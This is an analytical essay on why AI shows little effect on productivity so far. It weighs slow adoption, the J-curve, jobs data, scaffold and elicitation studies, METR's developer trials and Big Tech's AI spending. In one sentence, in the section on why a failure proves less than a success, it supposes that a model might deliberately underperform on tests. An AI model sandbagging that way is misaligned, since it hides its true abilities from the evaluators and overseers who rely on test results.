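In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists call this Solow's paradox. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s but slowed again about ten years later.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors to explain why their economic effects were still small. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the old shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine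 without stopping the others.

The productivity gains from factory electrification took about forty years to appear. Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. David dated the surge in manufacturing productivity to the 1920s, when electric motors supplied more than half of that power. Part of the delay was sensible, because owners had no reason to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. New and fast-growing industries electrified first.

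These precedents show that a long delay is possible. They are weaker evidence that AI's gains are on the way, because economists chose both cases after the technology had succeeded. A technology that never pays off also has no measurable effect on the economy in its first ten years.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson drew an accounting argument from this history in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a broadly useful technology also has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and organize its data. This work creates a lasting asset, as building a machine does, but national statistics mostly don't count it as investment. They include the hours people spent on it but not what those hours produced.

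An invented firm's staff work 100 hours a week, and an hour spent on customers' orders produces goods worth $100. In years 1 and 2, the staff spend 10 of those hours redesigning their work around AI. In year 3 they spend 5 hours on the redesign, and an hour on orders now produces $110. By year 4 the redesign is complete and an hour on orders produces $120. The last column values redesign hours at what they would have produced if spent on orders.

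| Year | Hours on orders | Hours on redesign | Goods per hour on orders | Measured output per hour | Output per hour, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | $110 | $104.50 | $110 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $120 | $120 | $120 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1, although nobody has become worse at their job. It then rises by 16% in year 3 and 15% in year 4, compared with 10% and 9% in the fuller count. Measured growth is too low while hours move into the redesign and too high when they move back.

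Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital. In simplified form, their correction is:

True growth ≈ measured growth + (*a* × growth of unrecorded investment) − (*b* × growth of the unrecorded stock)

Here *a* is unrecorded investment as a share of output, and *b* is the share of output that comes from the stock of past unrecorded investment. At first investment grows quickly and the stock is small, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later the investment levels off, but the stock keeps growing and earning a return. Economists who don't know about the stock will attribute its return to better technology, so measured productivity growth is too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

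The correction for computer hardware and software put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. Nobody records this investment directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred its size from what investors were willing to pay for companies. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how well investors valued those companies.

A rough calculation shows how much growth the J-curve could be hiding now. Economists at the Atlanta Fed (2026) estimate that US firms are raising their AI spending per employee by 50% this year, to about $2,000, or $280 billion in total. That is an increase of roughly $90 billion in an economy of a little over $30 trillion. If each extra dollar came with a dollar of unrecorded redesign, measured growth this year would be about 0.3 percentage points too low. With three dollars of redesign, the gap would be about 0.9 points. Either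 amount would matter next to growth of 2.1%, but nobody knows the true ratio, so people who favor the J-curve explanation can choose a ratio that fits their view.

Some of AI's value may never appear in these statistics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year in benefits from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, mostly from free or cheap tools. That is about half a percent of US output, so counting it would not show that AI has transformed the economy.

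### Evidence from company profits

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October 2026 that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology sector. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) explains that he based this on flat revenue per worker and profit margins at companies in the S&P 500 share index other than the "Magnificent Seven" technology firms. According to Slok's figures in Fortune (2026), margins at those seven rose from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the rest stayed near 10%.

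This comparison uses averages, which mix firms that have rebuilt their work around AI with firms that have bought a few subscriptions. Margins are also an indirect measure of productivity, because competition can force a firm to pass its savings on to customers. Other trends can also outweigh any effect of AI. Slok (2026) notes in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that health care margins have halved since 2015, a period that began well before chatbots.

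A capability sceptic can say that the payoff is small because the product is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such figures at this stage. A fast-transformation forecaster can answer that the AI companies matter most, and that an average insurer or grocer is poor evidence about them. Slok blames the delay on regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing processes. He thinks the gains may come eventually, perhaps too late to justify today's share prices. But in a February 2026 note reported by Fortune (2026), he said that AI might not follow a J-curve at all.

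*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) fits poorly with a payoff of zero. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. In the most exposed occupations, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable change in employment. They suggest that firms are keeping AI's productivity gains by holding down pay. If so, there is a payoff, but their estimate of $28 billion a year is a tenth of what firms are spending on AI and would hardly show in the margins of large companies.

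### Evidence from jobs

If firms were replacing workers with AI, employment might show it before productivity did. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States is short of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers say the gap comes from firms not hiring workers rather than laying them off.

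The size of the gap depends on the choice of trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Levanon, extended the 2015 to 2019 trend instead and found a gap of about 3 million, apparently for a somewhat larger group of jobs. The cause is also uncertain. The analysis that produced the lower figure lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, so AI can't have started the decline.

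Output in those industries kept growing while employment fell, so output per worker rose. Levanon credits these industries with much of the recent growth in national productivity. If AI caused even part of that growth, its effect on productivity is larger than most people assume, and there is less need for slow adoption as an explanation.

Studies of young workers give more support to forecasts of fast transformation. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees saw their initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%. *AI 2027* had predicted turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers in late 2026. Layoffs that companies blame on AI matter much less nationally. The Irish Times (2026) reports about 180,000 since May 2023, which is 12% of the Burning Glass gap even if AI caused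 all of them.

However, employment has grown at firms that use AI heavily. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched payments to AI vendors with online career profiles at 21,559 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Heavy adopters were the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in those months. Over the first two years, headcount was 10.2% higher at heavy adopters than at future heavy adopters that had not yet started, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Light adopters showed no detectable change.

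The comparison with later adopters helps because firms that bought AI were already larger and growing faster than firms that never did. But it doesn't rule out that firms buy a lot of AI when they expect to expand. The gains were also concentrated in the information sector. Above all, the study measured staff, not output, and a firm that adds 10% to both its workforce and its sales is no more productive than before.

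Narayanan and Kapoor can cite this result as evidence that AI is changing jobs gradually without eliminating them. *AI 2027* can explain it by saying that today's AI still needs people to work with it and that later versions won't. A capability sceptic can say that growing firms buy more of everything, including AI. The result is also compatible with the missing jobs, since heavy adopters may be taking business from competitors that then hire fewer people.

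Firms expected larger effects than they later reported. About a year ago, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In this year's survey, 14% said it had (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*).

### Is AI spreading slowly?

Adoption surveys disagree so widely that either side can find a figure that supports its view. Kharazian and colleagues compare several of these surveys, and Rike and Buchanan report a survey of workers conducted by the accounting firm PwC.

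| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | Firms using AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| US Census Bureau supplement, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Senior executives in four countries | Firms actively using AI | About 69% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of US executives, November 2025 | Firms actively using AI | About 78% |
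| PwC, August 2026 | US employees using AI at least a few times a year | 53% |
| PwC, August 2026 | US employees using AI often | 32% |

Much of the difference between survey figures comes from who answers and what counts as use. Most American firms are tiny, so a count of firms gives a lower figure than one weighted by employees. The Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services until it broadened the question in November 2025, so its earlier figures are not comparable with later ones. None of these surveys measures how much of the work AI does.

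The *AI 2027* writers reject the idea that AI spreads slowly. The AI Futures Project's mid-2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor cites studies in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The team argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals choosing software to predict sepsis, when the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor can ask a chatbot for advice without a purchasing committee or a training course. On this account, electric motors are a poor comparison because people can consult AI much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without rebuilding anything.

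Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between having access to AI and using it deeply. They cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this much use would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Generative AI reached more people than the personal computer had at a similar stage, but chatbots cost little or nothing to try, while computers were expensive.

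The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. This is a fair point about influence, but it is less convincing about productivity, which depends directly on how many hours people use AI. The survey's estimates imply that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive when people use it. At that rate, the share of work hours that involve AI would have to rise by four percentage points in a year to add one percentage point to that year's productivity growth. Nearly everyone could therefore use a chatbot occasionally without any visible effect on national productivity growth.

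More recent evidence also suggests that deep use lags behind access. Kharazian and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory, which found meaningful use of Claude in 33% of computer and mathematical tasks, although AI could in theory help with 94%. Executives told Peck that employees report gains that don't appear in company results. For example, AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. Some banks are holding back because they might be liable if an AI agent misused a customer's account. A firm that gives its staff chatbots but keeps every approval and meeting is much like a factory owner who used an electric motor to turn the old shafts.

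### How well the explanation holds up

Slow adoption has good support apart from the productivity figures. Usage records, worker surveys and executives' accounts all suggest that most firms have not reorganized around AI. The evidence also indicates how large the effect should be, which is often the weak point of such explanations. If AI touched only a few percent of work hours, its effect would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in the statistics. But that estimate of hours is more than two years old, and use has grown since. If a new survey found AI in 15% of work hours, the same 25% gain would imply a rise of almost 4% in the level of productivity since 2022, which economists should be able to detect.

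David published the slow-adoption explanation in 1990, and the J-curve paper came out before ChatGPT, so the explanation wasn't invented to excuse AI's small economic effects. But neither source gives a date for AI's gains, and a forecaster who cites them without adding one has made a prediction that is hard to prove wrong.

Both sides must apply the slow-adoption explanation consistently, which is harder for *AI 2027*. It can't say that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology and then blame an ordinary productivity figure on slow adoption, unless it accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between access and deep use. If it accepts that distinction, it must explain why better AI would make organizations change faster. Its explanation is that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganizing itself. Narayanan and Kapoor, in turn, must accept that if an ordinary productivity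 figure supports their view, a sudden jump in productivity counts against it.

The slow-adoption explanation also leads to different predictions than weak capability does. If AI is capable but firms are slow to adopt it, gains should appear first in firms that have redesigned their work and in young firms that had no old procedures to replace. If two firms have the same AI tools and only one reorganizes, that firm's productivity should fall at first and then rise above the other's. If AI is weak, firms that reorganize will never recover the cost.

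Some early evidence fits the first pattern. Messer (2026) reports in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that a 2025 Census Bureau working paper found a J-curve among early adopters of industrial AI, which is mostly a different technology from chatbots. In the study by Kharazian and colleagues, heavy adopters pulled ahead only in headcount, but they did so gradually, as one would expect if firms need time to learn. A better test would compare output per worker over time in firms that reorganized and in similar firms that bought the same tools but didn't reorganize. Even then, well-run firms may be more likely both to reorganize and to prosper anyway. A large company could avoid this problem by redesigning the work in randomly chosen branches before the others.

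Firms' budgets are another clue. The Atlanta Fed found spending rising steeply in the spring, while Slok wrote in the autumn that companies outside technology were pulling back. Their pulling back would be good evidence that the technology is weak if they had reorganized thoroughly and still saw no return, but it would show little about AI's ability if they had never changed how they work.

### How long a delay each view can survive

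Messer, whose company sells AI to businesses, expects AI to take five to eight years to show up in productivity data, compared with fifteen for computers. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Messer's estimate would put the effect between late 2027 and late 2030, while a delay as long as that for computers would put it in late 2037.

| Basis for the estimate | Delay | Gains due by |
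|---|---|---|
| Messer's forecast for AI | 5–8 years | 2027–2030 |
| Computers, by Messer's count | 15 years | 2037 |
| Factory electrification, in David's account | About 40 years | 2062 |

The starting date is an assumption that people can adjust. Someone who thinks the relevant technology is the AI agent of 2026 rather than the chatbot of 2022 can make every date about four years later.

Ordinary productivity growth in 2027 would be weak evidence against the fast-transformation view, which forecasts changes at AI companies first. *AI 2027* says those companies adopt AI almost at once, so slow adoption couldn't explain a failure of AI research to speed up. Slow adoption would be harder to defend as an explanation if AI able to do all white-collar work went on sale in 2028 and US productivity was still growing at about 2% a year in 2033. Five years is short compared with the delay for electricity,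 but the view holds that such AI would remove the obstacles that slowed electricity down.

A short delay before AI's economic effects appear would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view much more than a long one. If productivity growth doubled to more than 4% before 2030 and stayed there for several years, with the gains spread across ordinary industries, change would have come far sooner than the decades they predict. Ordinary growth into the 2040s would fit their view comfortably. They say in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they have not tried to put probabilities on their predictions, so readers have to choose such thresholds themselves. But they also call AI transformative, so slow adoption would no longer explain the small economic effects if firms that reorganized around AI in the 2020s had gained nothing from it by the late 2030s. The capability sceptics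 would then have the better account.

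## Unused capability as an explanation for weak performance

Slow adoption can't explain why a model fails when people are already using it and want it to succeed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

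One common explanation for weak performance is that the model has the ability but nobody has drawn it out. AI researchers call drawing out such an ability elicitation. Some people attribute this to poor prompts or a poor scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and information and controls when it stops. Others attribute it to too little computation while the model works, or to too little post-training, which is the training a developer gives a model after the main training run. Still others think users haven't learned to work with the system.

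Different versions of this explanation need different evidence. An engineer can test within days whether a scaffold is holding a model back by running the same model in a better one, but testing whether users are holding it back can take months because they have to learn to use it better. The explanation appeals mainly to people who expect fast transformation, because if models can already do more than they show, automated AI research may be closer than their failures suggest.

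### Early estimates of hidden ability

Most early forecasts of AI progress concentrated on the size of training runs. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much developers gain from cheaper improvements that they make afterwards. They expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

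Here C is the amount of computation used to train the model, and C′ is the amount developers would have needed to reach the improved score through a bigger training run alone.

Toolformer, for example, was a small language model that its developers fine-tuned, or trained further on specialised data, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and math, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. The fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold, and it took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues examined were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much computation as the original training.

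The researchers took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests. A large gain on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has unused general abilities.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder claim in 2024 in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that models are "hobbled" in obvious ways, and called removing these handicaps "unhobbling". In his view, GPT-4 already had most of the raw intelligence it needed. He expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents that resemble remote workers by 2027. Developers did turn chatbots into agents, and many programmers were using them by the end of 2025. But the developers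 also replaced GPT-4 with better models in that time, so the agents' success doesn't show how much unused ability GPT-4 had.

### What happens when only the setup changes

A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes the scaffold around it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting. The other two add a separate planning stage, and one of them also has a "rater" that reviews the work.

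On the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. The simplest scaffold had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the difference. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off.

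Starace also cites a 2025 estimate by Pimpale and colleagues for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the model scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

Recent tests on software tasks have found much smaller gains. METR (2026) compared models' time horizons in its own general-purpose scaffolds with their time horizons in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Neither agent clearly did better than METR's scaffolds. METR then gave Claude Code four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the result barely changed.

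*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a similar pattern. When the same model was run in different scaffolds, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens used per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40, so for these tasks a better scaffold mostly saves money.

Developers may now be training into their models the abilities that scaffolds used to supply. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a deliberately minimal scaffold reaches about 74% on SWE-bench Verified. It also describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which adding long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and adding tools raised it by 3.3, while changing only the system prompt lowered it by 2.3. A bad prompt is therefore a weak explanation for a recent model's failure at coding.

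The effect of a scaffold is hard to separate from the effect of extra computation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, and the ones that scored higher also cost more to run. Extra computation may have caused the gains, but the higher cost may also be partly a result of them, because an agent that reaches later levels keeps working for longer.

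It can also be unclear whose ability a scaffold reveals. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong AI models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912 on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. That scaffold included rules that did some of the reasoning for the model. The result is therefore poor evidence that the weaker model could track beliefs all along, though this need not matter to someone who only wants the task done.

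### METR's developer trial

The best-known dispute about unused capability concerns a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had each spent about five years on a large open-source project, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from the project and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

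The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI available. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, which the researchers adjusted because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and sitting idle.

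Someone who expects fast transformation can say that the models had the ability and the developers failed to use it. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and their use of the models involved relatively little computation. A capability sceptic can take the result at face value, as a sign that high benchmark scores don't translate into useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept either account, because they treat learning new habits as part of diffusion and also expect AI to struggle with knowledge that people have never written down.

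Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the code. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about how much it would help.

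The evidence that lack of skill caused the slowdown was weaker. AI slowed developers with experience of Cursor about as much as it slowed newcomers, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. After publication, a second developer disclosed more than 100 hours of earlier experience. AI had slowed this developer down, and combining the two cases reduced the estimated speedup to about zero.

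The trial provides less evidence about the effect of using more computation. Earlier studies had found speedups with equally light use of the models, so light use can't explain why this trial's result was different. But nobody in the trial tried, for example, running many attempts in parallel and picking the best, which might have helped.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

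| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Some people reported the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, but the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) rejects that reading. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of any speedup.

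The experiment became harder to run because developers had come to depend on AI. More of them refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led to more refusals. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

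The experiment therefore missed many cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, estimates an overall speedup of 6%, or about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The estimate of a 19% slowdown may therefore have been too pessimistic as well.

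Improvement in the AI explains the two experiments together better than ability it had from the start. If the models of early 2025 could already have sped these developers up, experienced Cursor users should have shown some sign of it. The participant found that later models needed far less guidance, and found a slowdown much easier to believe with the older models than with the newer ones. The evidence also counts against the idea that AI can't help experts on large projects, because the estimate for the returning developers moved from a slowdown to a probable speedup within a year. People who expected rapid improvement made a good forecast, even though hidden ability is a poor explanation of the original result.

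This conclusion is tentative because better models and better tools arrived together. To separate their effects, someone could give skilled users of today's coding agents a model from early 2025. The new recruits' measured speedup was only 4%, even though some worked on smaller and younger projects, where AI should have helped more. The missing tasks may account for the low figure.

METR has since tried other methods, including a survey published in May 2026 in which 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR regards surveys as useful but flawed, and the first trial shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

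METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of refusals by giving everyone an AI. Participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, which METR assigned at random. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. Random assignment makes it unlikely that more skilful users caused the difference, so this result also points to better models. But the study was a pilot with one task, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

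### Why a failure proves less than a success

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task, at least in that setup, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget. No number of failures can prove that the model would fail in every setup, because there is always another to try.

A model sometimes fails at a task in one setup that it could solve in another. *ReCreate* (2026) describes five scaffolds around the same model that together solved 184 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 by itself, so anyone who tested only that one would have recorded 37 failures on issues the model could solve. Some of those 37 may be due to luck rather than the choice of scaffold, since five attempts in the same scaffold would probably also solve more issues than one.

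A failure is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and it is stronger evidence when people have searched harder for that ability. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a model has some ability, and suppose a model without it would always fail. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much one failure should lower that confidence.

| Who tried | Chance of finding the ability if it exists | Believer's confidence falls from 0.80 to |
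|---|---|---|
| A casual user | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| A competent team | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| A team that tries nearly everything | 0.9 | 0.29 |

The calculation uses Strevens's formula, with "the search was good enough" as the auxiliary hypothesis. The formula is exact here because the failure has no other bearing on the claim.

A believer who counts every success and blames every failure on the setup can only become more confident. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by treating the failure of an old or badly equipped model as a limit of AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, found that the median paper used models well behind the best available at the time. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text it examined stated when the tests took place. A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case a failure would reveal even less about its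 ability.

### Putting limits on the claim

A believer who says a model could do a job "with the right scaffold" can't be proved wrong, but can make the claim testable by stating a budget, such as three weeks of engineering and $10,000 of computation. Evaluators already have rough figures for such budgets. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of time horizons, and less on the others. METR treats its published results as lower bounds. Evaluators can also raise the budget until the score stops improving, as METR did when it quadrupled the tokens for Claude Code.

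Another check is to forecast the gain before trying the new setup. Starace predicted that changing the scaffold would move at least one model's score by ten points or more on GAIA's easier tasks, and it did. He also predicted that the strongest models would be less sensitive to scaffolds than weaker ones, but Opus gained more on the harder tasks than the smaller Claude models did. That result counts against the assumption that hidden ability shrinks as models improve.

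Fine-tuning is a more demanding check than a better prompt. If developers train a model on a modest number of examples and it still fails on new ones, it probably lacks the ability. A success is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new. The fewer examples it takes, the more plausible it is that the model already had the ability. Outsiders often can't run this check. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation.

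How much hidden ability to assume also depends on what the estimate is for. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", under which developers introduce protections before a model visibly reaches a dangerous level, in case someone improves it cheaply later. People can reasonably assume abilities that nobody has shown when they plan for safety, but not when they forecast next year's productivity, because an ability has no effect on the economy until somebody draws it out.

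### How far the explanation can be trusted

Independent evidence supports unused capability as an explanation, but its strength varies with the version of the explanation and the task. Scaffolds have produced large gains on assistant tasks and for older coding models. For recent coding models, the gains are usually a few points, too little to explain a complete failure. Lack of user skill is the least certain version, because the trial that tested for it found almost no effect in the first 50 hours of practice and included too few people with more experience to be conclusive.

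The explanation was also published before the surprises it is now used to explain. Davidson and colleagues made their estimates more than a year before the developer trial, and Aschenbrenner set a 2027 deadline for unhobbling. Neither named the tasks that existing models would prove able to do, so their early statements lend little support to someone who uses the explanation for a specific failure today.

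If old models have hidden ability, they should keep getting better as people build new tools for them, without any new training. If improvement comes only with new models, the old ones probably lacked the ability. Anyone can run this comparison on old models that are still available, and it would cost far less than another trial with human developers.

A believer who blames a model's failures on a poor setup should include the cost of a better setup in any forecast that includes its benefits. Some of the improvements in the 2023 survey made a model about 100 times more expensive to run. Similarly, a sceptic who attributes a high score to the scaffold can't treat a bare model's failures as the limit of what AI systems can do.

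Epoch's work tasks would be a good place to apply these rules. Someone who thinks Fable 5.2 could already meet the employee standard could choose a scaffold, a budget and a deadline, and predict how many tasks it will complete. If the same model reaches the standard within those limits, Hong's result reflected the setup, but if only a later model does, the ability was missing in 2026.

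## AI spending as a sincere forecast or as a bubble

A handful of technology companies appear to be staking hundreds of billions of dollars on AI soon doing far more than it does now. Few others who make that prediction stake so much on it. The companies' capital expenditure goes mainly on data centers, chips and power. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the total for five US companies at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. They expected $755 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027.

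The table uses their figures for past years and for Oracle's plan, and the figures Fortune reported in October 2026 for the other four companies' plans.

| Company | 2022 | 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $132 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $91 billion | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $65 billion | About $170 billion |
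| Meta | $31 billion | $72 billion | Up to $145 billion |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $21 billion | About $65 billion |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, according to ifeng's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). The five companies have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). Future leases, some lasting 30 years, make up $1.3 trillion of this, and other orders make up $1.9 trillion. Some of this spending is unrelated to data centers.

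Even very profitable companies can't pay for all this spending out of income. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash, but its capex was $51.4 billion, leaving free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta's free cash flow also turned negative (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

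Professional investors have become uneasy about AI spending. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, the share who said companies were investing too much in AI exceeded the share who said too little by a record 38 percentage points, according to Stringham's *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026). The share who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy rose from 23% to 34% in a month, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026).

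People who expect fast transformation usually treat the spending as a sincere forecast by well-informed buyers. Capability sceptics usually call it a bubble, which would make it poor evidence about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits either explanation, because a technology that takes decades to spread can still attract too much money early on.

### What the spending reveals about belief

A short calculation shows how confident a company has to be before a project is worth its cost. Suppose a data center costs *I*, pays *V* if AI transforms the economy, and pays nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of transformation, the project breaks even when:

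p × V = I, so p = I ÷ V

A company that spends $200 billion for a possible $2 trillion must think transformation is at least 10% likely. Its managers may be much more confident, but the spending doesn't show it. If the possible payoff is $10 trillion, a 2% chance is enough to justify the same spending.

Most of this spending has other payoffs, because the same data centers run search engines, advertising and cloud services that rent computing power to customers. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter. If the project would earn *O* from ordinary products without any transformation, the break-even probability falls to (I − O) ÷ (V − O).

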